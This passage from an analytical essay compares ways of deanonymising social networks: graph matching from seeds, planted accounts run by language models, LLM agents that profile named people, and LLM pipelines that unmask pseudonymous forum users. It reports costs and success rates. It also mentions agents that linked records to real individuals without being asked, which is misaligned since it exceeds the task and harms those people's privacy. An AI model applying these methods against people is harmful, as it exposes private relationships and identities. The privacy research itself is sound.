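| Dev | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Elif | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Farid | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Carla's label has the highest score. The program next checks whether it wins by enough, dividing its lead over the runner-up by the standard deviation of all the scores. Here the result is about 0.8, and the attacker decides in advance what minimum to accept. Finally, the program runs the comparison in the opposite direction, from the label to the named network, and keeps the match only if it leads back to Carla. Each accepted match then serves as a further seed. (The full method scores incoming and outgoing links separately and adds the results.)

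Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this on 224,000 Twitter users and 3.3 million Flickr users, whose links they had collected in 2007 and 2008. They gave the program 150 seeds and checked its results against about 27,000 people they could recognise on both sites by name or username. The program identified 30.8% of these people correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and found no match for 57%, so about 28% of the matches it made were wrong. These percentages give more weight to users with more links.

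In 41% of the errors, the program chose somebody directly linked to the right person, and in 55% somebody who reported the same location. Narayanan and Shmatikov suggest that a human investigator could correct many of these errors. But an attacker who wants to know whether a particular employee talks to a particular journalist can't rely on this method. If the program had an independent 30.8% chance of finding each of them, it would find both only about 9% of the time. People close to each other in the network are probably easier to find together, so the true figure may be higher.

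The attack also needs enough seeds. In a separate test on pairs of graphs with over 100,000 users each, the process usually stopped after identifying at most a few dozen people when it started with fewer than about 15 seeds, and usually spread widely when it started with more than 45. Narayanan and Shmatikov caution that the threshold depends heavily on the networks. An attacker can get seeds from their own contacts, pay users for information about themselves and their friends, or plant accounts. At the rate of the LiveJournal simulation, three groups of seven planted accounts would identify 210 people. If the attacker chose targets with accounts on both networks, that would provide more seeds than the 150 used for Twitter.

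By the formula, those 21 accounts would cost about $1,450 for a year with a small model, or $1,005 with scripts. A large attack therefore doesn't need thousands of conversing accounts, the case where a model saves the most money over human operators.

The overlapping network is the harder requirement to meet today, since X no longer offers academics a free API. Bluesky's links are easy to collect, but they help only if the same people also appear in the published graph and have some of the same connections in both networks. The match between Twitter and Flickr worked even though the people on both sites shared less than 15% of their relationships.

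### Collecting public information

If the links are public, as on Bluesky, the attacker can copy them with the names attached. This mainly requires storage and time to collect the data. The attacker learns nothing this way about private friendships, messages or e-mails.

An attacker who starts with a name can also have a language-model agent search the web for information about that person. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) tested a system called IcebergExplorer, which collects facts and photographs of a given person and checks whether they belong together. It found that such a system can produce a more accurate profile than human experts, in much less time and for the price of a cup of coffee. The profile may include an employer, colleagues and relatives, so it can reveal some of the relationships the attacker hoped to find in the graph, but not private messages that left no public trace.

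Publishers sometimes release more than links, which makes this kind of search useful against the graph itself. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the Netflix Prize data, a set of film ratings published without names. In the version with the least information per person, the agents identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. On a benchmark built for the study, agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked. The Netflix data are not a social graph, but the result suggests that a publisher who adds interests, ratings or group memberships to each label may let an attacker identify people without planting anything.

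### Identifying people by what they write

Language models have had their clearest measured effect on a different method, identifying people from what they write under a pseudonym. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, summarised what each person had written, and asked an agent with web access to identify them. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declined to guess in nearly all other cases.

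Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so one correct identification cost between $1.50 and $6. By comparison, the seven model-run accounts in the earlier calculation cost $1,149, or about $16 for each of 70 people if the attack succeeds. The attacker also has to wait a year for the result.

Everyone in the test had chosen to link their account to their real name, so the agent would probably succeed less often with people who try to stay anonymous, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also tried the method on partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. Of the 33 interviewees who had talked about their past research, the agent apparently identified nine correctly and two wrongly. Nobody can fully verify these matches because the interviewees' names are not public.

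For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues divided the work into four steps. First, a model extracts identifying details from each person's posts, such as a profession or a home town. The second step converts these details into lists of numbers that are similar for similar people, and uses them to find the closest candidates. A more capable model then compares the best candidates and picks one or none. The last step rates how certain each match is, so the attacker can discard doubtful ones.

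The researchers used this to search for 987 LinkedIn members among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When they set the threshold so that 99% of the matches were correct, the program found 45.1% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the method that Narayanan and Shmatikov used on the Netflix data. The number of candidates made surprisingly little difference. With the threshold set so that 90% of the matches were correct, the program found 68.3% of the people when it searched 1,000 candidates and 55.2% when it searched 89,000.

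How much a person writes matters more. In a test that matched Reddit users by the films they discussed in different communities, the program found 3.1% of those who mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more. Someone who mostly reads, or who writes nothing personal, is much harder to identify this way.

Another difficulty is that many of the people an attacker looks for may not be among the candidates at all. Lermen and colleagues express the share of correct matches as

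precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR).

Here π is the share of people searched for who are among the candidates. TPR is the share of these whom the program identifies correctly, and FMR is the share it matches to the wrong candidate. FPIR is the share of absent people for whom it names somebody. Suppose, for illustration, that TPR is 45% and both error rates are 0.5%. If everyone searched for is among the candidates, about 99% of the matches are correct. If only one person in 100 is, that share falls to 47%. The attacker can demand more certainty, but will then find fewer people. In the researchers' test on Reddit profiles, the program could find at least 9% of those present at 90% precision, even when only one in 10,000 people searched for had a match.

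Identifying the person behind a pseudonym only sometimes reveals who that person is in contact with. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that LiveJournal made profiles and relationships public, although many of its users went by pseudonyms. They argue that, for an attacker, this is the same as a published graph without names. An attacker who identifies two people on such a network by their writing can see whether they are linked. If the agent found each of them independently with the 67% success rate from Hacker News, it would find both about 45% of the time, compared with only about 7% at the rate from the interviews.

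An attacker can also use text to complete an attack with planted accounts. If a forum's members use nicknames, the planted accounts reveal only which label belongs to which nickname. The attacker could then try to identify the person behind the nickname from their posts.

### When planted accounts are the only option

The routes differ in what they require and in whom they can identify.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What it reveals | Main limit |
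|---|---|---|---|
| Planted accounts | Accounts in the network before the release, then the file | Links between people the attacker has chosen | Useless for files that already exist |
| Matching two networks | The file, an overlapping network with names, and seeds | Links of many people, but not necessarily the chosen ones | Finds only people who use both networks |
| Collecting public links | Access to the platform | Links that are visible anyway | Misses private links |
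| Identifying people by their writing | Enough posts, and traces of the person elsewhere | Who is behind a pseudonym | Reveals links only if those are public |

An outsider who wants to know whether particular people are in contact on a private network has no good substitute for planted accounts if the publisher releases only the links, no other source has recorded enough of the same relationships, and the outsider cannot recruit a few members. An example would be a future open release of who messaged whom on a patients' forum that anyone can join. If the members use nicknames and never discuss each other in public, neither their writing nor a second network is likely to reveal who writes to whom in private.

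Such cases are rare, because the network has to let strangers join but keep its links secret. An outsider usually can't open an account on a company's internal network, where contacts between employees may be just as sensitive. On an open forum, a planted account can also read whatever ordinary members can. If members greet each other by name or mention meeting for coffee, the attacker may learn about their relationship months before the publisher releases anything.
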